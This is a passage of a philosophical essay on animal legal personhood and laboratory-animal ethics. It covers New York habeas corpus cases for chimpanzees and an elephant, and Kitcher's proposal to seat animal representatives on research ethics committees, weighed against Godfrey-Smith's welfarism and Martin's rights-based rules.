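American campaigners also went to court. In December 2013 the Nonhuman Rights Project, founded by the lawyer Steven Wise, petitioned judges in New York for writs of *habeas corpus*, court orders that require a custodian to justify holding someone. The petitions were for four chimpanzees: Tommy, who lived alone in a cage in a shed; Kiko, also kept alone; and Hercules and Leo, who were in a research facility at Stony Brook University. The law divides the world into persons and things, and only a person can have habeas corpus, so the petitions depended on whether a chimpanzee could be a legal person.

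In 2014, in a case known as *Lavery* after Tommy's owners, an appeals court in Albany ruled that Tommy, a chimpanzee, could not be a legal person. The judges reasoned from the social contract that society gives rights in exchange for duties, and that a chimpanzee cannot bear legal duties, take on responsibilities or be held accountable for its actions. They acknowledged in a footnote that some humans cannot either, but said this made no difference because human beings *collectively* can bear legal responsibility.

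That reply is the argument from kinds, and it does not follow from the social contract. If rights are one side of an exchange, someone who can give nothing in return has no claim to them, whatever the rest of the species can do. If membership of a group that can bear duties is enough, rights no longer depend on the exchange. A second New York appeals court ruled against Tommy and Kiko in 2017, and said that humans who cannot bear duties have rights because they belong to the human community. This explanation is simpler, but it no longer bases rights on duties at all.

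Seventeen philosophers, Fenton among them, submitted a brief to New York's highest court in February 2018, and thirteen of them expanded it into *Chimpanzee Rights*. Andrews and colleagues argue that the judges were wrong to treat personhood as a product of the social contract. In Hobbes, Locke and Rousseau, people who are already persons make the contract and become citizens through it. A being that takes no part in the contract, such as an infant, can therefore still be a person. They add that these writers thought people had natural rights before there was any contract, so rights cannot all be granted in return for taking on duties.

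The first point is a good objection to the wording of the ruling. The second helps Tommy less than it seems to, because Hobbes's natural right puts no obligation on anyone else. If Tommy had such a right, his owner would have one too, and could go on caging him. Locke's natural rights do bind others, but Locke also thought the lower animals were there for people to use. The brief's appeal to Rawls and Rowlands is stronger, though it brings back the dispute about whether the parties behind the veil could turn out to be apes.

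Andrews and colleagues also report that the judges relied on a misquotation. The judges' definition of a person as a subject of "rights and duties" was traced by the campaigners to *Black's Law Dictionary*, which had misquoted a 1907 textbook that said "rights or duties". The dictionary's editor promised a correction. Under the original wording, being unable to bear duties doesn't exclude a chimpanzee from being a person, although it takes a further argument to show that the chimpanzee has rights.

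The high court declined to hear the case in May 2018. Judge Eugene Fahey agreed on procedural grounds but wrote separately that whatever a chimpanzee is, it is not merely a thing. By then Hercules and Leo had reached a sanctuary in Georgia, though no court had found that they had a right to go there.

In June 2022 the same court did decide the case of Happy, an Asian elephant at the Bronx Zoo. It held by five votes to two that habeas corpus protects the liberty of human beings and does not apply to an elephant. Chief Judge Janet DiFiore, writing for the majority, repeated the point about duties and warned that ruling for Happy would call into question animal farming, pet ownership and the use of animals in medical research. Judge Rowan Wilson, dissenting, answered that judges had used the writ to free enslaved people whom the law then treated as property. He argued that a court could therefore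 decide whether Happy's confinement was unjust without first deciding that elephants were persons for every purpose.

Courts have disagreed about whether an animal can be granted habeas corpus. In 2016 a judge in Mendoza, Argentina, granted it to Cecilia, a chimpanzee living alone in the city's zoo, declared her a non-human legal person and had her sent to a sanctuary in Brazil. American courts have rejected similar petitions. In January 2025 the Supreme Court of Colorado ruled unanimously against one for five elephants at a zoo in Colorado Springs, and in October 2025 the Michigan Court of Appeals rejected one for seven chimpanzees at a private zoo.

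The Colorado judges held that habeas corpus is unavailable to a non-human animal, however sophisticated its mind or social life. On that view, the experiments with raisins and tokens have no bearing on the law. An ape that could make an offer, keep its word and explain the rule it was following would still need a legislature to grant it freedom, even though a human who could do none of these things would already have a right to it.

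## Speaking for animals on ethics committees: Kitcher (2015) and after

The philosopher Philip Kitcher wants people to speak for laboratory animals, including mice, on the committees that review experiments, as the Great Ape Project wanted human guardians to speak for apes in court. In *Experimental Animals*, Kitcher (2015) treats ethics as a kind of negotiation, much as Scruton did, but he does not limit it to those who can negotiate.

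### Ethics as an unfinished project

Kitcher thinks ethics began more than fifty thousand years ago in small bands of people who depended on one another but often failed to respond to one another's needs. They worked out rules that made it easier to live together, and later societies have kept revising those rules. He compares this revision to progress in medicine, which overcomes particular problems without aiming at a final state. The rules now cover the whole human species, and Kitcher, following Charles Darwin, thinks they could come to cover animals too.

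He calls himself a contractualist, but he uses the word for a method of making decisions. People should hold a conversation about the problem in front of them, or imagine one if they cannot hold it, under three conditions:

- The conversation includes the perspectives of everyone affected.
- The participants have the best available information. Someone who claims a right to use animals because Genesis is literally true breaks this condition.
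- The participants are mutually engaged, which means that they sympathise with one another's concerns and look for a decision all of them can live with.

Nobody has the authority to announce the answer, though Kitcher thinks a philosopher may be good at guiding the discussion. Unlike Rawls's parties, the participants know who they are, and they settle one problem at a time.

Mice cannot take part, and neither can infants, many people with severe cognitive disabilities or people not yet born. Kitcher points out that we already let others represent these people, and argues that we can do the same for animals. Carruthers had objected that nobody would appoint a trustee for animals without already believing that animals deserve protection. This objection is less of a problem for Kitcher, because his participants are real people with existing moral beliefs, and many already think animals deserve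 some protection.

Kitcher still has to explain why including animals would be progress and not just a change. If ethics solves the problems of living together, it is unclear why it should cover a caged mouse, which causes people very little trouble. Kitcher could say that the basic problem is our failure to respond to the needs of others, and that mice have needs. But Carruthers disputes that mice are among the "others".

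The Australian philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith gives a similar account of the origin of ethics and offers a reason for extending it to animals. In *Boundaries of Consideration* (2023), he argues that once people have to defend their rules to one another, they come under pressure to treat similar cases alike. New facts can add to this pressure, as when experiments suggest that an animal feels pain much as we do. He doesn't think this forces any particular answer, since people also have to decide which similarities matter. In his view, even after we discover which animals are sentient, we still have to decide how far to extend moral consideration.

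### Who should sit on the committee

Research institutions usually fill their oversight committees with medical professionals. Kitcher would give many of the seats to representatives of those with the most at stake, the patients who need a treatment and the animals who may suffer for it. The animals' representatives would be experts on pain and on the normal life of the species. Fewer seats would go to medical researchers, some interested in the proposed work and others able to judge it with detachment. The largest group might be open-minded outsiders, willing to study the science and to sympathise with everyone affected. Kitcher offers this as a starting point and would find the right balance by trial.

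Kitcher would be wary of appointing animal rights activists, because he thinks many of them are no more committed to mutual engagement than religious fundamentalists are. This worry is reasonable when people refuse to listen, but someone can listen carefully and still conclude that no harmful experiment is acceptable. A committee that excluded her for that reason would have decided the main question before it met. Choosing members for their expertise can also bias the outcome, because many of the people who know most about laboratory mice work in laboratories.

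The representative's role is also unclear. In the test case, a representative who acted as C's lawyer would refuse the experiment however large the benefit, since C gets none of it. But Kitcher also wants representatives to sympathise with the patients and expects them to give way sometimes, which makes them more like jurors than lawyers. As a representative's sympathy with A and B grows, it becomes less certain that anyone is speaking for C.

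### Controlling pain and providing a good life

Kitcher separates the complaint that experiments hurt animals from the complaint that they distort animals' lives. He agrees that researchers should avoid causing extreme pain and should use painkillers, but he does not think they have a duty to eliminate pain altogether. He argues that natural selection guarantees that animals will suffer, and that anything we do, including growing crops, changes which of them suffer. He criticises what he calls "Peaceable Kingdom Thinking", which contrasts the evils of the laboratory with a gentle life in nature.

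This corrects a romantic picture of the wild, but it does little to justify an experiment. A farmer who ploughs a field may kill mice he would rather not have there, whereas a scientist who gives a mouse cancer needs it to have cancer. Everyone affects how much animals suffer, but that doesn't mean everyone may cause suffering on purpose.

The second complaint would remain even if painkillers worked perfectly. Scientists breed mice to develop human diseases, keep them in artificial surroundings and kill them early. As a remedy, Kitcher proposes a period of "lab-normal" life before any intervention. A mouse would have a year in which it could satisfy every drive that experts on its physiology and behaviour recognise. He takes responsible pet owners as his model.

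It is not always easy to know what a mouse wants. Kitcher notes that mice in cages with equipment for play and exploration sometimes have higher levels of stress hormones, which could mean excitement or anxiety. An essay in Nautilus magazine is more critical of existing housing, arguing that the small steel and plastic boxes the law allows themselves cause suffering.

The proposal would also be expensive. A laboratory that now uses two- or three-month-old mice would have to house them for a year first, by which time they would be middle-aged. For monkeys, Kitcher wants a period equivalent to a lifespan, which for capuchins is about 25 years in the wild. In practice this would limit brain experiments to monkeys that were very old or terminally ill. He sees no such problem with experiments that fit into a monkey's ordinary day, such as giving two neighbours different food and watching how they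 react.

Kitcher has only a partial solution for research that needs young animals. Christiane Nüsslein-Volhard and Eric Wieschaus won a Nobel Prize for work that involved breeding tens of thousands of fruit flies whose development stopped at early stages. Those flies could not have had a year of good life first. Kitcher hopes that geneticists can learn to make mature animals show juvenile traits, but admits that they might have to experiment on young animals to learn how. He would let a committee waive the year of good life if it placed an unjustified burden on researchers. Almost every laboratory could say that a year's delay was a serious burden, so this exception could leave the rule with little effect.

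The good year also affects how we should count C's loss. Suppose scientists breed C for the experiment, give it a life worth 3.5 out of a possible 4, and then use it. If C would otherwise have lived out its life, it loses 0.5. If C would otherwise never have existed, one could say it loses nothing. People defend humane farming in the same way, and Singer admits that he has no decisive refutation of that defense, in a passage from *Animal Liberation Now* that Godfrey-Smith quotes in his online notes to a later book. But the argument is dangerous if C is human. Nobody thinks that parents may use a child in a harmful experiment because they had the child for that purpose and gave it several happy years.

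### The comparison with wild mice

To show that a laboratory life might not be so bad, Kitcher compares it with life in the wild. He uses an estimate that 45% of wild mice die each month, so 55% survive. If the rate stays the same, the proportion still alive after a year is

0.55¹² ≈ 0.00077

or just under eight in ten thousand. A committee might therefore wonder whether a year of regular food and company, followed by a managed death, is really worse than what a wild mouse can expect.

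The estimate comes from a small study of a different species. Collins and Kays (2014), in *Patterns of Mortality in a Wild Population of White-Footed Mice*, put radio collars on 32 white-footed mice, a North American species, whereas laboratory strains descend from house mice. Predators, mainly weasels, caused 93% of the deaths. Daily survival was 0.98, give or take 0.01. That margin has a larger effect on annual survival, which is the daily rate multiplied by itself 365 times.

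| Daily survival | Alive after 30 days | Alive after a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 40% | About 0.15 in 10,000 |
| 0.98 | 55% | About 6 in 10,000 |
| 0.99 | 74% | About 255 in 10,000 |

Earlier fieldwork fits the bottom row best. Schug, Vessey and Korytko (1991), in *Longevity and Survival in a Population of White-Footed Mice (Peromyscus leucopus)*, caught more than 1,800 mice in Ohio over seven years and found that 2.3% remained in the population for more than 345 days. This is about thirty times Kitcher's figure, though the two studies did not measure quite the same thing. The Ohio study counted mice that moved away as gone and missed those that died very young. *Effects of climate and density on the survival of white-footed mice*, which analyses 34 years of trapping, finds that the influence of weather and crowding on survival changed over time, so no single monthly survival rate applies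 to every year.

Kitcher is right that very few wild mice reach their first birthday, since even 2.3% is a small proportion. But the comparison covers only how long mice live. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Godfrey-Smith complained that people who discuss wild animals dwell on predators and forget that the animals also lie in the sun and have companions. He added that, at least for birds and mammals, one cannot always judge a life by adding up its good and bad hours, because a success such as raising young can redeem earlier hardship.

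A laboratory mouse also would not otherwise be living in the wild. Kitcher makes this point himself when he says that releasing one into the woods would be cruel. Keeping the mouse in a laboratory doesn't save it from predators it would otherwise have faced, and wild mice still die. We would not let someone harm a child today on the grounds that most children in some earlier century died young. A captive animal's life should be judged against what its keepers could provide, which is the standard Kitcher uses when he describes the lab-normal year.

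### Consent and who bears the cost

Kitcher thinks the deepest objection to representing animals on ethics committees is that it still treats them as tools. He suggests that representatives can speak for humans who cannot speak because many other humans can, and we can project their consent onto those who can't. No mouse has ever agreed to an experiment, so we have no consent to project and can only impose our own plans on mice and call it cooperation. This cooperation is also strange because animals make nearly all the sacrifices and humans get most of the benefits, though veterinary medicine gains something too. The main cases in which humans made such sacrifices without consenting are crimes like the Tuskegee syphilis study and the experiments of Nazi doctors.

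The objection is right about animals but overstates how well we can infer what other humans would accept. I may be willing to take part in a painful study, but that is no evidence that someone who has never been able to understand the question would be willing too. The law does not rely on such projection. The Mental Capacity Act limits the risk that people who cannot consent may be exposed to, even if they would probably have accepted more, and the human C's representative cannot waive this protection.

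Kitcher's proposal depends on the claim that we can represent animals because we already represent infants. But an infant's representative may not agree to a harmful experiment for other people's benefit, even if the infant has a happy year first. If an animal's representative may agree to one, the animal is not represented in the way infants are, which is a problem for the analogy.

### Volunteering one's own body

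Kitcher answers that some humans should offer to end their lives in the same way. He dreads dementia more than death, and would be glad for researchers to keep his body alive a little longer and use it, brain included, for whatever they found useful, provided they controlled his pain. He compares this with donating organs, trying untested drugs during a terminal illness, and signing a living will to have life support withdrawn. He thinks that if such volunteering became common, humans and animals would be contributing to a shared project, and experimenting on animals would no longer imply that they are mere equipment.

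He suggests that, as safeguards, volunteers should talk at length with their families and renew their consent at regular intervals. Doctors should tell them how often diagnoses are wrong, because a patient with locked-in syndrome can appear to have no mental life while remaining fully aware. Researchers should not go ahead if the later self finds the procedures horrifying. But a person with advanced dementia cannot renew consent, so the last renewal has to come before the experiments can begin. From then on the volunteer depends on other people to notice fear or resistance, as a laboratory animal does.

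Kitcher would consider going further and letting a remorseful prisoner serving a life sentence volunteer while healthy. Kitcher also says that parents of children with devastating genetic diseases might find ways of "conferring meaning on blighted lives". The prisoner would at least be choosing for himself, although it is hard to tell whether a choice made in prison is free. But a child would not be choosing at all, so if Kitcher means that parents could volunteer a child for harmful research, he has abandoned consent where it is most needed, and the human C would lose the protection that the law now gives.

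It is also hard to see how one being's willingness could permit anyone to use another. If I give a kidney to a stranger, that does not permit the surgeon to take yours. Kitcher's claim is slightly different. He argues that human volunteers would show that being an experimental subject is a worthwhile, even noble, way to live and die, and that a committee could consider this when deciding for animals. He adds that we may compliment animals by supposing that they would be as selfless as the volunteers if they developed a moral sense. But very few humans have volunteered, though most have a moral sense.

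The volunteer's death is noble largely because he chose it and understood what it was for. A mouse can do neither, so the procedure has no such meaning for it. The volunteer also gives up a period of life that he regards as worse than death, while a healthy one-year-old mouse may have good months ahead of it. The two sacrifices would be more alike if scientists waited until the mouse was old and failing, which is closer to what Kitcher proposes for monkeys.

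His other comparison is with national service, which many countries have required of young people without asking for their consent. Conscripts bear burdens for others, and society may be justified in imposing those burdens. But conscripts are usually expected to survive, they share in the benefits, and they can later vote to end the system.

Volunteering could still answer a charge of hypocrisy. Singer asked whether researchers would be willing to use a human being with a similar mind, and a society of volunteers could truthfully say that it asks nothing of animals that it refuses to give. That would be fairer than present practice, but A and B would still not have C's permission.

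### The dogs of 1921

The discovery of insulin is Kitcher's best example. In Canada in the summer of 1921, Frederick Banting and Charles Best gave dogs diabetes by removing their pancreases. An extract containing insulin kept one dog alive for ten weeks, and at least ten more dogs died of the disease in later experiments. Until then, a child diagnosed with type 1 diabetes could hope to live for perhaps another year. By 1923, insulin was available in many countries. It has since saved millions of lives, including those of some animals.

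Kitcher's mother was one of the patients. Doctors diagnosed her diabetes a year after the experiments, when she was in her early teens, and she survived another year until insulin reached Britain. He writes that he owes his life to Banting and Best and their dogs, and that offering his own body would partly repay the debt.

On a utilitarian calculation the case is easy in hindsight, because a dozen or so dogs died and millions of people lived. But Kitcher warns that few experiments have such a clear result, and most come with no guarantee of a treatment for any particular disease. The greatest successes are therefore a poor guide for judging a proposal whose outcome nobody knows.

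Some people with diabetes call the dogs heroes. Kitcher understands the feeling but distinguishes these dogs from one that runs into a burning building to rescue a child it knows. He says that Marjorie, the best known of them, "had heroism thrust upon her". That seems right, and it counts against his hope of describing such animals as partners in a shared project. His gratitude to the dogs makes sense even if they contributed nothing willingly. One can be grateful for a benefit and still think the person who provided it had no right to provide it that way.

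### Godfrey-Smith on welfare and betrayal

In *Living on Earth* (2024), which discusses both the insulin research and Kitcher's article, Godfrey-Smith defends a view he calls welfarism. In *Living On Earth, Online Notes*, he explains that welfarism focuses on how well each animal's life goes for that animal. Unlike utilitarianism, it does not justify harming one animal by pointing to benefits for others. Unlike a Kantian view based on autonomy, it allows people to control an animal's life if the life is peaceful and good.

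He tests such lives by imagining being reincarnated into them. He told 80,000 Hours that he would rather not come back at all than come back as a factory-farmed pig, but would happily return as a cow on a humane farm. The same test helps explain Kitcher's lab-normal year, since many people might accept a year as a well-kept mouse with a painless end if the alternative were no life at all.

Far fewer would choose to be a laboratory beagle. According to Godfrey-Smith, American laboratories used about 58,000 dogs in 2019, most of them beagles, and in some studies researchers force dogs to swallow harmful substances every day for months. A laboratory can legally keep a dog thirty inches long in a cage three feet square. If the cage has twice that floor area, the laboratory never has to let the dog out for exercise.

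Welfarism therefore supports Kitcher's demand for a good life before an experiment, but it gives less guidance on the experiment itself. Godfrey-Smith says that the view does not yet cover clashes of welfare, and a painful procedure that might cure a patient is such a clash. Welfarism might permit a painless death at the end of a good life, as on a humane farm. If the final weeks have to be painful, a committee needs a further principle.

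In his notes, he also discusses betrayal, in connection with both farming and laboratory dogs. He quotes a former animal researcher who says that beagles become victims because they are docile. A good year could make the betrayal worse, because a dog that had spent the year with kind handlers would have more reason to trust them on the day of the experiment. The concern is weaker for mice, which may not trust anyone, and weaker still if the animal never notices that anything has changed.

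Godfrey-Smith gives consent a smaller role than Kitcher does. In *Boundaries of Consideration*, he argues that respect for people's choices is a good way to organise human society, but that concern for welfare becomes more suitable for animals with simpler forms of agency. On this view, the main problem is what happens to a mouse, not its inability to consent. This avoids the awkward search for something like a mouse's consent, but it leaves the status of the human C uncertain, since C's agency is as limited as a chimpanzee's.

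### Applying the rules for human subjects

Angela Martin, a philosopher at the University of Basel, takes the comparison with infants more literally than Kitcher does. In *Animal Research that Respects Animal Rights*, Martin (2022) asks what would follow if animals had inviolable rights like those of humans, without arguing that they do. She answers that we should then reform animal research to match research on humans who cannot consent, but need not abolish it.

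She starts from seven requirements that Ezekiel Emanuel, David Wendler and Christine Grady drew up for human studies, and applies each to animals:

1. *Social value*: the research must answer an important question, and animals must be among those who benefit.
2. *Scientific validity*: the methods must be sound, and researchers must report them fully so that nobody repeats the work needlessly.
3. *Independent review*: committee members must not belong to the institution whose work they judge, and at least one must be a trained ethicist.
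4. *Fair subject selection*: scientists must not choose a species because it is cheap and easy to obtain.
5. *A favourable balance of risk and benefit*: there must be an upper limit to the risk, however useful the results would be to others.
6. *Informed consent*: since animals cannot give it, researchers must look for assent and respect sustained dissent, as Kantin and Wendler proposed for chimpanzees.
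7. *Respect for the subjects*: researchers must protect the animals' welfare during the study and afterwards find them homes or sanctuaries, instead of killing them routinely.

Martin bases the animals' rights on the Five Freedoms, a welfare standard that a British advisory council drew up for farm animals in 1979. These are freedom from hunger and thirst, from discomfort, from pain and disease, and from fear, and freedom to behave normally. She adds a right to go on living. Together these rights would stop scientists from giving animals diseases or breeding them solely for research. Scientists could still observe animals, do studies that involve little or no harm, use the bodies of animals that died naturally, and test treatments on animals already ill that might benefit.

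| Experiment | Kitcher | Martin |
|---|---|---|
| Giving a healthy dog diabetes to test insulin | Possible after a long good life, if a committee agrees | Forbidden |
| Giving a mouse cancer after a good year, with painkillers | Possible, if a committee agrees | Forbidden |
| Testing a promising drug on a dog that is already ill | Possible, if a committee agrees | Allowed if the dog may benefit or the risk is minimal |
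| Letting a chimpanzee play a video game when it wants to | Acceptable as part of a good life | Allowed |

In the test case, Martin's rules would forbid the experiment on all three versions of C, even if the benefit were a thousand times larger. Such rules could also have delayed insulin. Banting and Best might have tried their extract on dogs that already had diabetes, but finding enough of them would have taken time, and people would have died during each month of delay. Martin says that abolishing animal research would deprive animals of its benefits. That is true of veterinary trials, but it is a weak argument for research on healthy mice, since almost nobody is trying to cure mice for their own sake.

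Martin's conclusions depend on the premise about rights, which many people reject. Godfrey-Smith told the radio programme Writer's Voice that he regards rights as valuable political constructs, not as part of nature (*Interview Transcript-Peter Godfrey-Smith*, 2024). He accepted that people might extend them to animals, but thought that trying to reduce suffering directly was also coherent. Someone who agreed with him could adopt many of Martin's rules without believing that animals had rights before anyone granted them.

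Tom Beauchamp and David DeGrazia looked for rules that both supporters of research and defenders of animals could accept. As Martin reports, they proposed six principles. Three concern benefits to society and require that there be no alternative method, that the expected net benefit be positive, and that the benefit be valuable enough to justify the harm. The other three forbid unnecessary harm, require researchers to meet the animals' basic needs, and set an upper limit to harm. Savulescu, in *The Six Principles, Philosophy, and Applying Human Ethics to Animals*, calls them arguably the most constructive step in the ethics of animal experiments in fifty years. The principles go beyond the 3Rs by requiring that the aim of an experiment be worth the harm, but they still allow some harm to an animal that gets nothing in return.

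### How real committees work

Existing committees fall well short of what either Kitcher or Martin wants. Martin complains that many American committees consist largely of animal researchers and veterinarians who themselves depend on such research. Even if these members judge their colleagues' proposals honestly, they may all overlook the same things because they share a background.

According to Martin, committees also often apply different standards to the same studies. Many follow national rather than international guidelines, so approval in one country may mean much weaker protection than approval in another. An animal's fate therefore depends partly on which committee reviews the proposal. Adding representatives would not necessarily make verdicts more consistent, and Martin's call for clearer international standards addresses this problem more directly than Kitcher's faith in conversation.

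Kitcher's second condition, the best available information, is also poorly met. Martin cites evidence that scientists often describe their methods in too little detail in their applications, and that committees approve the work anyway because they trust the scientists. Some scientists may take precautions they do not mention, but a committee needs a proper explanation of the methods to judge whether an experiment is likely to produce useful knowledge, and it needs that judgement to weigh the benefit against the harm. It also cannot easily find out whether someone has already done the experiment, because scientists do not have to register animal studies as they do human ones, and they often leave negative results unpublished.

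Some countries have come closer to giving animals representatives. Swedish committees reserve half of their ordinary seats for laypeople, including members from animal-protection organisations. In the Swiss canton of Zurich, such organisations nominate three of the eleven members of the commission that reviews experiments, and the commission can appeal if the authorities approve a project against its advice. It appealed after the canton's veterinary office approved two projects on macaques in 2006. In 2009 Switzerland's Federal Supreme Court ruled against the projects because the expected benefit did not justify the burden on the monkeys. The three nominees could not have outvoted the rest of the commission, so they needed to persuade others, as Kitcher would wish, but this would have achieved nothing if the commission had been unable to appeal.

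Zurich also had a publicly funded lawyer who represented animals in prosecutions for cruelty, though not in decisions about experiments. In March 2010 about 70% of Swiss voters rejected a proposal to require such lawyers in every canton, and Zurich abolished its own post later that year.
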